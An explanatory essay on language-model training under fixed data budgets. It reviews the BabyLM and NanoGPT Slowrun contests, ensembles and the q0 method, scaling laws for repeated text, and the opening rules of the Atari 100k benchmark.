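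The main track, Strict, allows 100 million words. Strict-Small allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023, a Loose track also allowed unlimited data other than language, such as images or music.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets an item right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A supplement applies the same method to conversation. In one type of item, a speaker asks a question beginning "Can I", and the model should give a reply beginning with "You" a higher probability than the same reply beginning with "I".

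Two other sets of tests involve fine-tuning. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test understanding, for example whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS tests which of two rules a model prefers when its training examples fit both. In one task, every training example that contains an adjective also contains the word "the". The model then has to label sentences that have only one of the two, such as "A big dog barked". A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that always follows the superficial rule scores −1.

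The organisers removed test items containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. This is fair to models trained on that corpus, but it also removes the rare words on which a model trained on trillions of words would have its greatest advantage.

### LTG-BERT and the comparison with Llama 2

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, including 118 models in Strict-Small. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text-only tracks. It is a slightly modified version of LTG-BERT, which Samuel and others had designed for training on 100 million words.

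LTG-BERT learns in the same way as BERT. Training hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. This probably helps when text is scarce, because each new pass can hide different tokens and so pose new questions about the same sentences. LTG-BERT combines this with four published changes to the transformer:

- Attention, the step that updates the representation of each word using the other words, handles a word's content and its position separately. This may make it easier to learn roles such as "subject" that many different words can fill.
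- The network rescales its internal signals at more points, which keeps them at a similar size from layer to layer.
- In the rest of each layer, one learned signal multiplies another and can therefore switch it off.
- Training starts from smaller parameter values.

ELC-BERT adds a fifth change. Each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers instead of just the last one.

For comparison, the organisers ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 through the same tests. Wilcox and colleagues later retrained ELC-BERT for only 20 epochs:

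| Model | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE and SuperGLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT, 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT, retrained for 20 epochs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best baseline, 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The winning model, ELC-BERT, beat Llama 2 on both grammar tests and on MSGS but lost on GLUE. Its combined score was 0.74, against 0.71 for Llama 2. MSGS counted for a fifth of that score but contributed 0.042 to ELC-BERT's lead, more than the whole difference of 0.03. The GLUE test conditions also favoured ELC-BERT, because the organisers lacked the computing power to fine-tune Llama 2 on those tasks and gave it examples in the prompt instead. Llama 2 still won on GLUE by six points.

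Llama 2 is still far more capable in general. Wilcox and colleagues report that models from the contest often produce repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, follow instructions poorly and learn little from examples in the prompt. Llama 2 is far better at writing, following instructions and learning from examples, but the contest mostly tests whether a model can compare or classify sentences.

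Charpentier and Samuel trained ELC-BERT for more than 450 epochs in Strict and more than 2,000 in Strict-Small. The Strict model therefore processed at least 45 billion words, about as many as BERT, from a corpus 3% of the size. When retrained for only 20 epochs, ELC-BERT fell behind Llama 2 on all four tests and no longer clearly beat the other top entries. LTG-BERT without the fifth change did about as well. The retraining didn't copy the original set-up exactly, but Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the design had stood out because of the large number of epochs.

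The winner of the Loose track built new training passages by joining chunks of text from different contexts, repeating this 40 times for each chunk. This produced as many training samples as a 4-billion-word corpus would provide, and it worked better than training on the original samples 40 times.

### GPT-BERT

In 2024 Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again with GPT-BERT, a model that combines BERT's gap-filling with the next-word prediction of GPT models. A GPT-style model predicts each token from its output at the previous token, while a BERT-style model normally predicts a hidden token from its output at the gap itself. GPT-BERT shifts the gap-filling predictions by one position, so that it predicts a hidden token from its output at the token just before the gap.

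In next-word prediction on the sentence "The dog chased the cat", the network's output at "dog" has to be "chased". In gap-filling, where training hides "chased", the output at "dog" must again be "chased", but the network can also see "the cat". Because the answers are in the same place, a single set of parameters can train on both tasks. In *GPT or BERT* (2024), Charpentier and Samuel made two copies of the text, one prepared for each task, and drew each batch from one of the two at random. A ratio of one next-word batch to seven gap-filling batches worked well. According to the paper, the finished model can then serve as either a next-word predictor or a gap-filler.

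The second round again drew 31 papers, but only 64 models. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 out of 100 on the text tests in Strict, against 67.8 for the runner-up and 64.8 for the best baseline. In Strict-Small it scored 70.4, so it did better with 10 million words than any rival did with 100 million. On BLiMP it scored 86.1%, within 2.5 points of the human score.

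GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, a new test of world knowledge. Its 58.4% was the best score, and most entries scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many teams had first reported 60 to 70%, but the way the testing software resolved ties had inflated their scores. The training corpus may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests.

The new freedom to choose text also weakened the limit. Some teams had GPT-4 write simple stories or rephrase sentences for their models. This text counts towards the 100 million words, but it carries knowledge from a model trained on far more words.

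### Computation and scores

The success of long training runs in 2023 led the organisers to ask how much of the winners' advantage came from computation. In 2024 they plotted each model's average score on the text tests against the FLOPs used to train it, and found that scores tended to rise with FLOPs in all three tracks. They then fitted a regression that predicted the score from the logarithm of training FLOPs, the basic network design and the track, allowing for differences between research groups. The predicted score rose by 2.7 points per unit of the logarithm (p < 0.01), and none of the network designs had a statistically significant effect.

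The size of this relationship depends on whether the logarithm is base 10 or natural. Ten times as much computation goes with 2.7 more points if it is base 10 and 6.2 more if it is natural. GPT-BERT's lead of 7.9 points over the runner-up would correspond to about 840 times as much computation in the first case and 19 times as much in the second. The regression also doesn't prove that computation caused the higher scores, since groups with more hardware may also have more experience or more time for tuning. The shorter ELC-BERT run is more direct evidence of a causal effect.

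So rankings in a contest that fixes only the data don't reflect learning methods alone, because a rival method with the same computation might have done as well as the winner. In a regression, Mueller and colleagues found that new training objectives were associated with 4.5 more points, new datasets with 4.8 and changes to the architecture with 3.5. The regression did not include FLOPs, so some of these gains may have come from longer training.

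In 2025 the organisers capped the number of words a model could process, counting repeats, at 100 million in the Strict-Small track and a billion in the others. That allows about ten epochs. The 2023 winner would have been at least 45 times over the limit. The submission form also asked for the FLOPs used in training and development. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the tracks cap words and epochs but not FLOPs. Entrants could therefore still use a larger model or do more arithmetic on each word.

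The 2026 rules kept the limit on repetition and again did not limit computation. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for not limiting computation: counting FLOPs is harder than counting words and might deter entrants, and by some estimates the entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain. They admit that richer groups can still afford more trial runs, but the resulting recipes are at least cheap enough for others to reproduce.

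### The 2025 round

The third round received 32 models. Its organisers kept BLiMP, GLUE and EWoK and added tests of how closely a model resembles people, with separate prizes for the two kinds of score. The new tests include whether the words a model finds improbable are the ones people read slowly, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. A new Interaction track let a larger model give feedback during training. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared the entries with baselines that included GPT-BERT, retrained within the new limit:

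| Track | Language score: winner | Language score: best baseline | Human-likeness: winner | Human-likeness: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

In Strict, no entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on either score. GPT-BERT's advantage therefore did not depend on hundreds of epochs. This is the contest's best evidence so far that a method, and not just more repetition, improved learning from a fixed text. The language winner in Strict was a diffusion model, a masked model trained with widely varying shares of the text hidden.

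The language winner in Strict-Small chose which tokens to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict, and it nearly matched the Strict winner with a tenth of the text. The human-likeness winner in Strict-Small used a mixture of experts, a network made of specialised parts. In the Interaction track, the winning model completed stories, and a Llama model graded its completions for coherence, readability and creativity. The grades then served as rewards for reinforcement learning.

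Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong link between FLOPs and scores in the two text tracks. This would be expected if most of the earlier link came from repetition, but the evidence is weak because these tracks had only 22 entries and some of the reported FLOPs can't be right. The organisers' chart for Strict-Small goes down to about 10^5 operations, while a single pass over 10 million tokens with a million-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^13.

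### Ideas borrowed from childhood

Many entrants tried to make training more like a child's development, but most of these ideas helped little. The most popular was curriculum learning, which orders the text from easy to hard. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it, ranking sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for a model to predict. Most found no consistent improvement, including one team that systematically varied the vocabulary, the order of the text and the training objective. In 2024, curriculum learning was associated with scores 3.6 points lower, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In 2025 it was again popular but not among the best approaches.

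Researchers disagreed about this idea before the contest began. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that a small network learned sentences with embedded clauses only if it started with simple ones or with a limited memory. In 1999 Rohde and Plaut repeated such tests with more realistic text and found that holding back complex sentences could even hurt. Wilcox and colleagues think BabyLM's results support Rohde and Plaut.

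Training on simplified speech to children doesn't seem to help reliably either. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained models on either child-directed speech or Wikipedia in English, French and German. They used both next-word prediction and gap-filling, and found no consistent advantage for child-directed speech on three grammar tests.

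Adding images also did not help. In 2024, three teams entered eight models in a track that paired text with pictures, and none beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 didn't either. Another team replaced written words with the sounds of speech, and its models got better at tasks such as recognising plausible invented words but worse at the standard tests. Models with built-in linguistic preferences scored 7.3 points lower in the 2024 regression.

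These results come from transformers on a particular set of tests, so they don't show that children gain nothing from simple speech or from seeing what people are talking about. Images may also have failed to help because current networks combine different kinds of input poorly.

### The fourth round

The 2026 round was part of a workshop at EMNLP, a language processing conference held in Budapest in October. A new multilingual track gave entrants 100 million tokens to divide among English, Dutch and Chinese, adjusted for how much text each language needs to express the same content. Dutch is close to English and uses the same script, while Chinese is distant from English and uses a different one, so the track can show whether learning one language helps with another. The organisers dropped the image and interaction tracks but allowed images and interaction in the Strict and Strict-Small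 tracks.

The winners and final scores don't appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper on a model trained only on French, reports that on 6 May, well before the deadline, the best score on a native grammar test in any of the three languages was 80.75%, for English. The French model scored 85.97% on a Quebec French test, but the two tests use different sentences, so the scores don't show which model learned more.

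Entrants in the multilingual track also have to keep their model from learning one language worse than the others. *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* (2026) describes an entry whose developers tracked the average loss over the three languages and the imbalance between them. The English tracks had a hidden test, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) identifies as the English part of Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense.

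*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports the results of a separate Chinese contest, in which 18 teams took part in the final stage. The overall winner adapted its training to the Chinese writing system. A curriculum-trained model was also among the top entries, but one strong entry isn't enough evidence that the order of the training text was the reason.

### What the models can say about children

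Wilcox and colleagues conclude from the first round only that a general-purpose network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. To relate this to the debate over the poverty of the stimulus, they looked separately at the BLiMP tasks on constructions that linguists have cited in that debate, such as questions in which a word has moved far from its usual place. On average, the entries did about as well on these as on the rest. Nearly all the top models also scored above zero on MSGS, which suggests that they relied on more than superficial patterns. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested eight models from the 2024 round by a different method and also found signs that they had learned grammatical constructions.

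This weakens the claim that the input alone can't teach these rules, but it doesn't show that children learn them the same way. Even ten epochs over 100 million words add up to a billion words, ten times what a child hears by 13. A transformer also keeps every word of a passage available at once, which human working memory can't do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) argues that such models work on different principles from infants, which makes them less relevant to theories of how people acquire language. The paper still supports continuing the contest and tying it more closely to research on children.

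Text is also a poor substitute for a child's experience. Children hear a continuous stream of sound, or watch signing, and have to work out where words begin and end, whereas a model gets its words already separated. But children have the advantage of seeing what people are talking about and getting answers when they speak. Wilcox and colleagues accept that text is a compromise, chosen partly to attract more entrants. They argue that getting separated words doesn't help models enough to undermine conclusions about grammar and meaning. That argument is more convincing for grammar than for vocabulary, because much of learning words is connecting sounds with things.

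The choice of text is another weakness. The amount that adults speak to children varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups, so no single mixture is typical. The BabyLM corpus also contained more toxic and hateful sentences than the corpora used to train larger models such as BERT, and the organisers released a cleaned version in 2026. Recordings made from the child's point of view would be a better source, but when Wilcox and colleagues wrote, researchers had collected several orders of magnitude less than one child takes in.

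## NanoGPT Slowrun: a fixed text and almost unlimited computation

BabyLM's organisers responded to very long training runs by limiting how many times a model may go through its text. In February 2026 the company Q Labs opened a contest with the opposite approach, NanoGPT Slowrun, which gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and lets them use almost as much computation as they like. Much of the contest's starting recipe came from an experiment at Stanford University.

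### Why a large model overfits 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model on a fixed text with unlimited computation. They expect language models to end up in roughly this position, because the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows only about 3%. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for what a person takes in by age 18.

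They first tried the usual responses to scarce text, training for more epochs and using a larger model, but both stopped helping. A model with 300 million parameters did best after eight epochs and then got worse. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the loss by less than 0.1.

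The largest model had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the ratio that the Chinchilla law suggests. A network that large can fit its text by memorising it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, analysed this in a simplified setting where every passage mixes general patterns with details that occur nowhere else. After training on a passage, the network can use those details to identify the passage and reproduce what comes next, which doesn't help it predict new text. They proved that in this setting a network trained in the ordinary way can come to rely almost entirely on the details.

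Weight decay counters this by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero. A general pattern provides that push in nearly every batch, but a detail from one passage provides it only once per epoch. In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate (the size of the update step) times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 removes 0.01% per step, and a setting of 3.2 removes 0.32%.

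Kim and colleagues tuned the decay separately for each model size. The best setting was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 (32 times the usual value) for the two largest models. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, and each model could train for twice as many passes through the text as before.

If memorised details are the problem, hiding parts of the text should also help, because it makes passages harder to recognise. Xu and colleagues tested this by also training the model to predict the next token from copies of the text with random tokens blanked out. On 100 million tokens, with strong weight decay already in place, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It also raised accuracy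 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, though guessing gives 50%.

Their experiments also corrected an earlier comparison. Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, had seemed better at learning from scarce text than ordinary next-token models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the next-token model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had come from a badly tuned baseline, as with the LSTM that Melis and colleagues retuned.

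### Ensembles and the 5.17× result

With computation free, there is no natural size at which to compare two recipes, since a larger model is always a little better. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the loss that each recipe would reach in the limit. For single models with tuned weight decay, they trained four sizes and fitted this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.431 + 0.05/N^1.02

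The curve gives a loss of about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the loss approaches an asymptote of 3.43. This estimate comes from fitting three constants to four points, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds changed it by up to 0.02.

Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different starting parameters and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single infinitely large model. The estimated limit for a very large ensemble of models this size was 3.34.

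Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which several features of an example can each predict the answer, but a single network tends to learn only one of them, and networks with different starting points learn different ones. Kim and colleagues also found that models trained until they overfit slightly make a better ensemble than models tuned to do best alone, which fits the theory.

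They then let both the size and the number of models grow. For each of the four sizes, they estimated the limit for a very large ensemble, and they fitted another curve through those four limits. This gave an estimate of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the standard recipe.

The data-efficiency multiple comes from a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curve reaches the ensembles' loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, which is 5.17 times 200 million. The multiple is sensitive to small differences in loss, and an error of 0.02 in the 3.17 would change it by about 0.35. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of about 1.9, so the excess above that floor is about 1.8 for the standard recipe and 1.25 for the ensembles, a ratio of almost 1.5. The excess falls roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.235,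 so the standard recipe needs 1.5^(1/0.235), or a little over five, times the text to match the ensembles.

The 5.17× figure is therefore for an ensemble that nobody can train. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a multiple of 3.75×, and their best single model reached 2.09×.

An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation. They generated new text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a single model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the same size.

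### The Slowrun tracks

Slowrun entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest validation loss wins. The tracks differ only in how much computation they allow. Three allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s. The fourth is nominally unlimited, but *NanoGPT Slowrun* sets a practical ceiling of 64 H100s for seven days. That would cost about $20,000 at the price Q Labs gives for its baseline run, which took 47 minutes and cost $12.

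Q Labs modeled the baseline on the Stanford experiment. Muon did better than three other optimizers. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion until Q Labs added weight decay of 1.6 and dropout, after which the larger model did better. The baseline's loss was 3.402.

These were the records in early May 2026, with data-efficiency multiples that follow from a reference table Q Labs published in June:

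| Track | Computation used | Best loss | Data-efficiency multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 GPU-hours | 3.332 | 4.4× |
| One hour | 8 GPU-hours | 3.195 | 6.1× |
| Two hours | 16 GPU-hours | 3.144 | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | about 2,200 GPU-hours | 3.001 | 12.1× |

Extra computation brought diminishing gains. Going from 15 minutes to an hour lowered the loss by 0.07 per doubling of compute, and going from one hour to two lowered it by 0.05. Between the two-hour and unlimited records, the loss fell by 0.02 per doubling.

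Better methods mattered about as much as more computation. In two months, contributors to the one-hour track cut the loss by 0.207, slightly more than the remaining gap of 0.194 to the unlimited track. Shuffling the text before every epoch reduced the loss by 0.026, and shuffling whole documents later helped in both the one-hour and 15-minute tracks. Several other records came from averaging a model's parameters over the last part of training, which gives some of the benefit of an ensemble without having to run several models.

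Averaging the predictions of eight separately trained models gave the unlimited track its first big improvement, from 3.402 to 3.264. Training each model partly to imitate the one before it gave a further improvement of 0.04. In a March 2026 post, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of ten models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

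### q0: many models from a few training runs

Training each member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, because every new model has to learn the basics of English again. In June 2026, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, described a method that gets many models out of each training run. The team, mostly from Q Labs, cites Solomonoff induction as its inspiration, since that also averages the predictions of many explanations of the same data. The method has three steps:

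1. **Cyclic training.** Two copies of a network with 1.8 billion parameters start from different random values and train for 128 epochs each. Training runs in cycles of two epochs. The learning rate starts each cycle high and falls to 8% of its peak, while weight decay rises from 70% of its peak to the full value. The large early steps push the network away from its previous solution, and the small late ones let it settle into a new one. A snapshot of the parameters at the end of each cycle gives 64 models per copy, or 128 in all.

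2. **Chain distillation.** From the ninth cycle on, the network learns partly from the text and partly from the predictions of its previous snapshot, which get 45% of the weight. The text provides only the one token that came next. The snapshot provides a probability for every token, so the network also learns which other words would have been plausible. The snapshot has seen the same text, so this adds no new data, but Mandal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such students did better than their teachers.

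3. **Learned weighting.** About 132,000 tokens stay out of training. A short optimisation finds the weight for each snapshot that gives the combined prediction the lowest loss on those tokens. To save computation during use, one can keep only the snapshots with the largest weights.

Distillation makes successive snapshots more alike, which is a drawback because an ensemble needs variety. Mandal and colleagues add random noise to the parameters at the start of each cycle to restore a little of that variety. The final loss was still lower with distillation (3.0034) than without it (3.0283).

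The weights also favour variety over individual quality. When Mandal and colleagues kept eight snapshots, only two were among the eight with the lowest individual loss. The other six were worse on their own but made up for mistakes that the rest shared.

For comparison, Mandal and colleagues trained eight separate models for 32 epochs each, 256 epochs in total, and reached a loss of 3.0476. With q0 they matched that after about 56 epochs and reached 3.0034 after 256. A larger run, with five copies and 960 epochs, reached 2.987. The best 256-epoch result requires more computation during use, because all 128 snapshots must process every token. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the snapshots into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, but didn't try it.

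### What a multiple of 12 means

The multiple for q0 comes from a table of validation losses for models trained with nanochat, Karpathy's training program, on different amounts of FineWeb text. At each amount, the table gives the best of three model sizes:

| Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7324 |
| 200 million | 3.8834 |
| 400 million | 3.3673 |
| 600 million | 3.1999 |
| 800 million | 3.1257 |
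| 1 billion | 3.0462 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.0026 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.9668 |

The q0 loss of 3.0034 lies between the entries for 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens. It is 0.0428 below the 1-billion-token entry, and the two entries are 0.0436 apart, so linear interpolation gives 1.196 billion tokens, or 11.96 times the 100 million that q0 trained on. For the 960-epoch run, the multiple is 12.9. In its 256 epochs, q0 processed 25.6 billion tokens, 21 times as many as in a single pass over 1.2 billion.

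Some of the 12× reflects a weak reference. The reference is a nanochat run on 100 million tokens, which Q Labs describes as a single epoch, and its loss was 4.73. Mandal and colleagues trained their own network on the same amount of text for one ordinary epoch, with no snapshots or distillation, and got a loss of 3.802, which is a multiple of 2.3× in the table. Four ordinary epochs gave 3.365, or 4.0×. Slowrun's first baseline had a multiple of 3.9×, so q0 improved on it by a factor of about three. Kim and colleagues used a multi-epoch recipe as their reference, so their 5.17× can't be compared directly with the 12×.

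The reference is also somewhat noisy. Its loss should fall more slowly as the amount of text grows, but it drops by 0.020 from 1.4 to 1.6 billion tokens and by 0.034 at the next step. In the range that matters for q0, a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the multiple by about half a point.

Multiples based on benchmark scores are much less precise. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the 256-epoch model scored 68.2%, which corresponds to 17×. The larger run scored 67.7%, or 14.7×, despite its lower loss. The standard error was about one percentage point, and a score one point below 68.2% would have given 10×.

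Every Slowrun record uses the same validation text, so recipes may gradually fit it, as in the speedrun. In q0 the weights came from separate text, but Mandal and colleagues used the validation loss to choose the number of snapshots. Any resulting error is probably small. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of about 3, close to their average, the average over 10 million tokens is accurate to about 0.001. Picking the best of many trials can therefore produce a false gain of a few thousandths. Some records beat the previous one by only 0.002 or 0.003, but the overall improvement from 3.402 to 3.001 is far too large to be luck. Q Labs plans to replace the validation text over time.

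### How much repetition can replace text

A multiple of 12 at 100 million tokens would matter a great deal if it also held at 10 trillion. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more text because the curves they fitted for their recipes had nearly the same exponent and the same floor. If two recipes share both, the amounts of text they need stay in a constant ratio.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about repetition. They used more than 250,000 H100-hours to train models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens, and measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. A repeated token is worth almost as much at first, and then less with each pass, until further passes add nothing. For N parameters and D tokens of text, they found that repetition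 can add at most R × D tokens' worth of new text, where

R = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

and K is a constant of about 56,000. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, R is about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters, 3 for one with a billion and 1.3 for one with ten billion. A 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that about four epochs are nearly as good as new text. By extrapolating their formula, Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs are the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models with more text should repeat it less.

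In that comparison the text grows along with the model. When the text stays fixed, as in Slowrun, the two exponents almost cancel, so R depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the size of the model. R is about 30 for 100 million tokens and about 4 for 10 billion. The constants are very uncertain, but R clearly falls as the amount of text grows. Slowrun's text is so short that repeating it is unusually valuable, so a multiple measured there probably overstates what the same methods would save a company with trillions of tokens.

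The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues measured ensembles, on at most 1.6 billion tokens, while Qin and colleagues measured single models. Ensembles might keep their advantage after repeating the data stops helping. But the assumption of a shared floor is hard to check with so little text. Kim and colleagues estimated a floor of about 1.9, while Xu and colleagues, who also trained on small amounts of web text, got 0.3 from a different formula that fitted their data well. Both estimates are far below any loss the two groups measured.

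Qin and colleagues also tested text that another model had paraphrased. Paraphrases worked better than repeating the original text for small models with little text. By extrapolation, they would not help models with more than 7 billion parameters and plenty of text. The paraphrasing model had 1.7 billion parameters and had already trained on other text, so some of the gain may have come from that text. BabyLM had the same problem with stories that GPT-4 wrote.

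### Scaling laws for repeated text

In Qin and colleagues' formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the Chinchilla law that lets the loss rise again. In the simplest version, the extra loss is P × R × N/U, where R is now the number of epochs after the first, U is the number of different tokens and P is a constant fitted to the results, so overfitting gets worse with more repetition, a larger model or less text.

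To test this, they used several laws to choose a model for the same budget, then trained each model. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as new, gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs. Their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and this larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, which helps explain why such strong decay keeps giving the best results when text is scarce.

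This supports the main idea of q0, that after a certain point it is better to train more models than to keep training the same one. Mandal and colleagues found that even with their cyclic runs, training a single copy of the network was best only up to about 128 epochs. Beyond that, it was better to start a second copy.

Xu and colleagues found a different fault in the Chinchilla law. It adds a penalty for too few parameters to a penalty for too little text, so the gain from extra text should be the same for every size of model. In their experiments, going from 100 to 400 million tokens helped large models much more than small ones. They proposed a law in which the two shortages interact:

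L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here E is the floor, and ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts from parameters to text. When fitted to results for up to 300 million tokens, the formula predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. This weakens calculations based on the Chinchilla law, such as Patel's.

The benefit of repetition also depends on how the parameters learn. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied sparse training in *When Data Is Scarce*. In this method, only some of a network's connections are active at any time, and the program regularly changes which ones. With half of them active, repetition could make a text worth at most 7.9 times its length, compared with 5.4 times for an ordinary network.

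### Looped models and synthetic warm-ups

Looping, or repeating layers, saved space for a Parameter Golf entrant, and it also adds depth without adding parameters that could memorise details. The q0 network has 30 layers and runs ten of the middle ones five times, so each token goes through 70 layers. In the one-hour track, two records in March came mainly from repeating a block of layers during the last three epochs, and together they lowered the loss by 0.017.

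Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta and MIT tested the idea more widely in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), training models with up to a billion parameters on up to 155 billion tokens. Looped models with a billion parameters reached a given loss with fewer tokens than ordinary ones. The gains shrank as the number of loops grew, and with up to 32 loops some models got worse or became unstable. This happened sooner when there was less text per parameter.

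Looping also saves more parameters than computation. At 300 million parameters, a network with twice as many distinct layers did better than a looped one that used about the same training compute. Ekbote and colleagues used at least ten tokens per parameter, while q0 has about one token for every 18 parameters, so their results don't show how many loops would be best in Slowrun.

Another way to use computation is to generate more training data. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or the changing cells of a grid that follows a random rule, before it trains on natural language. This is meant to teach the model to track structure before it sees any English. Researchers had reported that it improved perplexity by several percent.

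*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that those gains varied between repeated runs, tokenizers and natural languages. In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement from the grid sequences. They then changed the scale of the random values that represent tokens at the start of training. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and training on the grid sequences first no longer gave an advantage over it.

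They also gave each method the same total compute. With 100 million tokens of natural text and 10^18 FLOPs, spending 1%, 5% or 10% of the budget on artificial sequences always gave a higher loss than spending all of it on more epochs of the natural text. The models also lost most of what they had learned from the sequences once they switched to English. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the model's English.

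When pre-pretraining was added to the normal compute budget, it lowered the loss at 50 and 100 million tokens of natural text, but not at a billion. Slowrun's unlimited track is closer to this situation because it sets almost no limit on computation. The equal-compute test allowed only two or three epochs over the 100 million tokens, when repeated text is still almost as good as new text. The 256-epoch q0 run used at least 200 times as much compute. Stern and colleagues did not test whether artificial sequences help after that much training, when more repetition no longer does.

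## Atari 100k: two hours of play per game

Entrants in the language contests all get the same text. In Atari 100k, a program has to gather its own examples by playing video games, and the rules limit it to just under two hours of play per game. They don't limit how much computation it can do on those examples.

Programs learn these games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The program's input is the screen, its actions are joystick moves and button presses, and its rewards are points. DQN, the DeepMind program that first learned dozens of these games from the screen, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow from it. After each move, DQN adds the points it just won to the estimated value of the best action on the next screen, and training moves its old estimate towards that sum.

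DQN is model-free, which means it learns what actions are worth without learning to predict what the game will do. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which it can use to practise or plan ahead.

### The rules and the scores

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games and starts every game with an untrained network. Each step repeats one action for four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. DQN originally trained for 200 million frames per game, about 925 hours of play.

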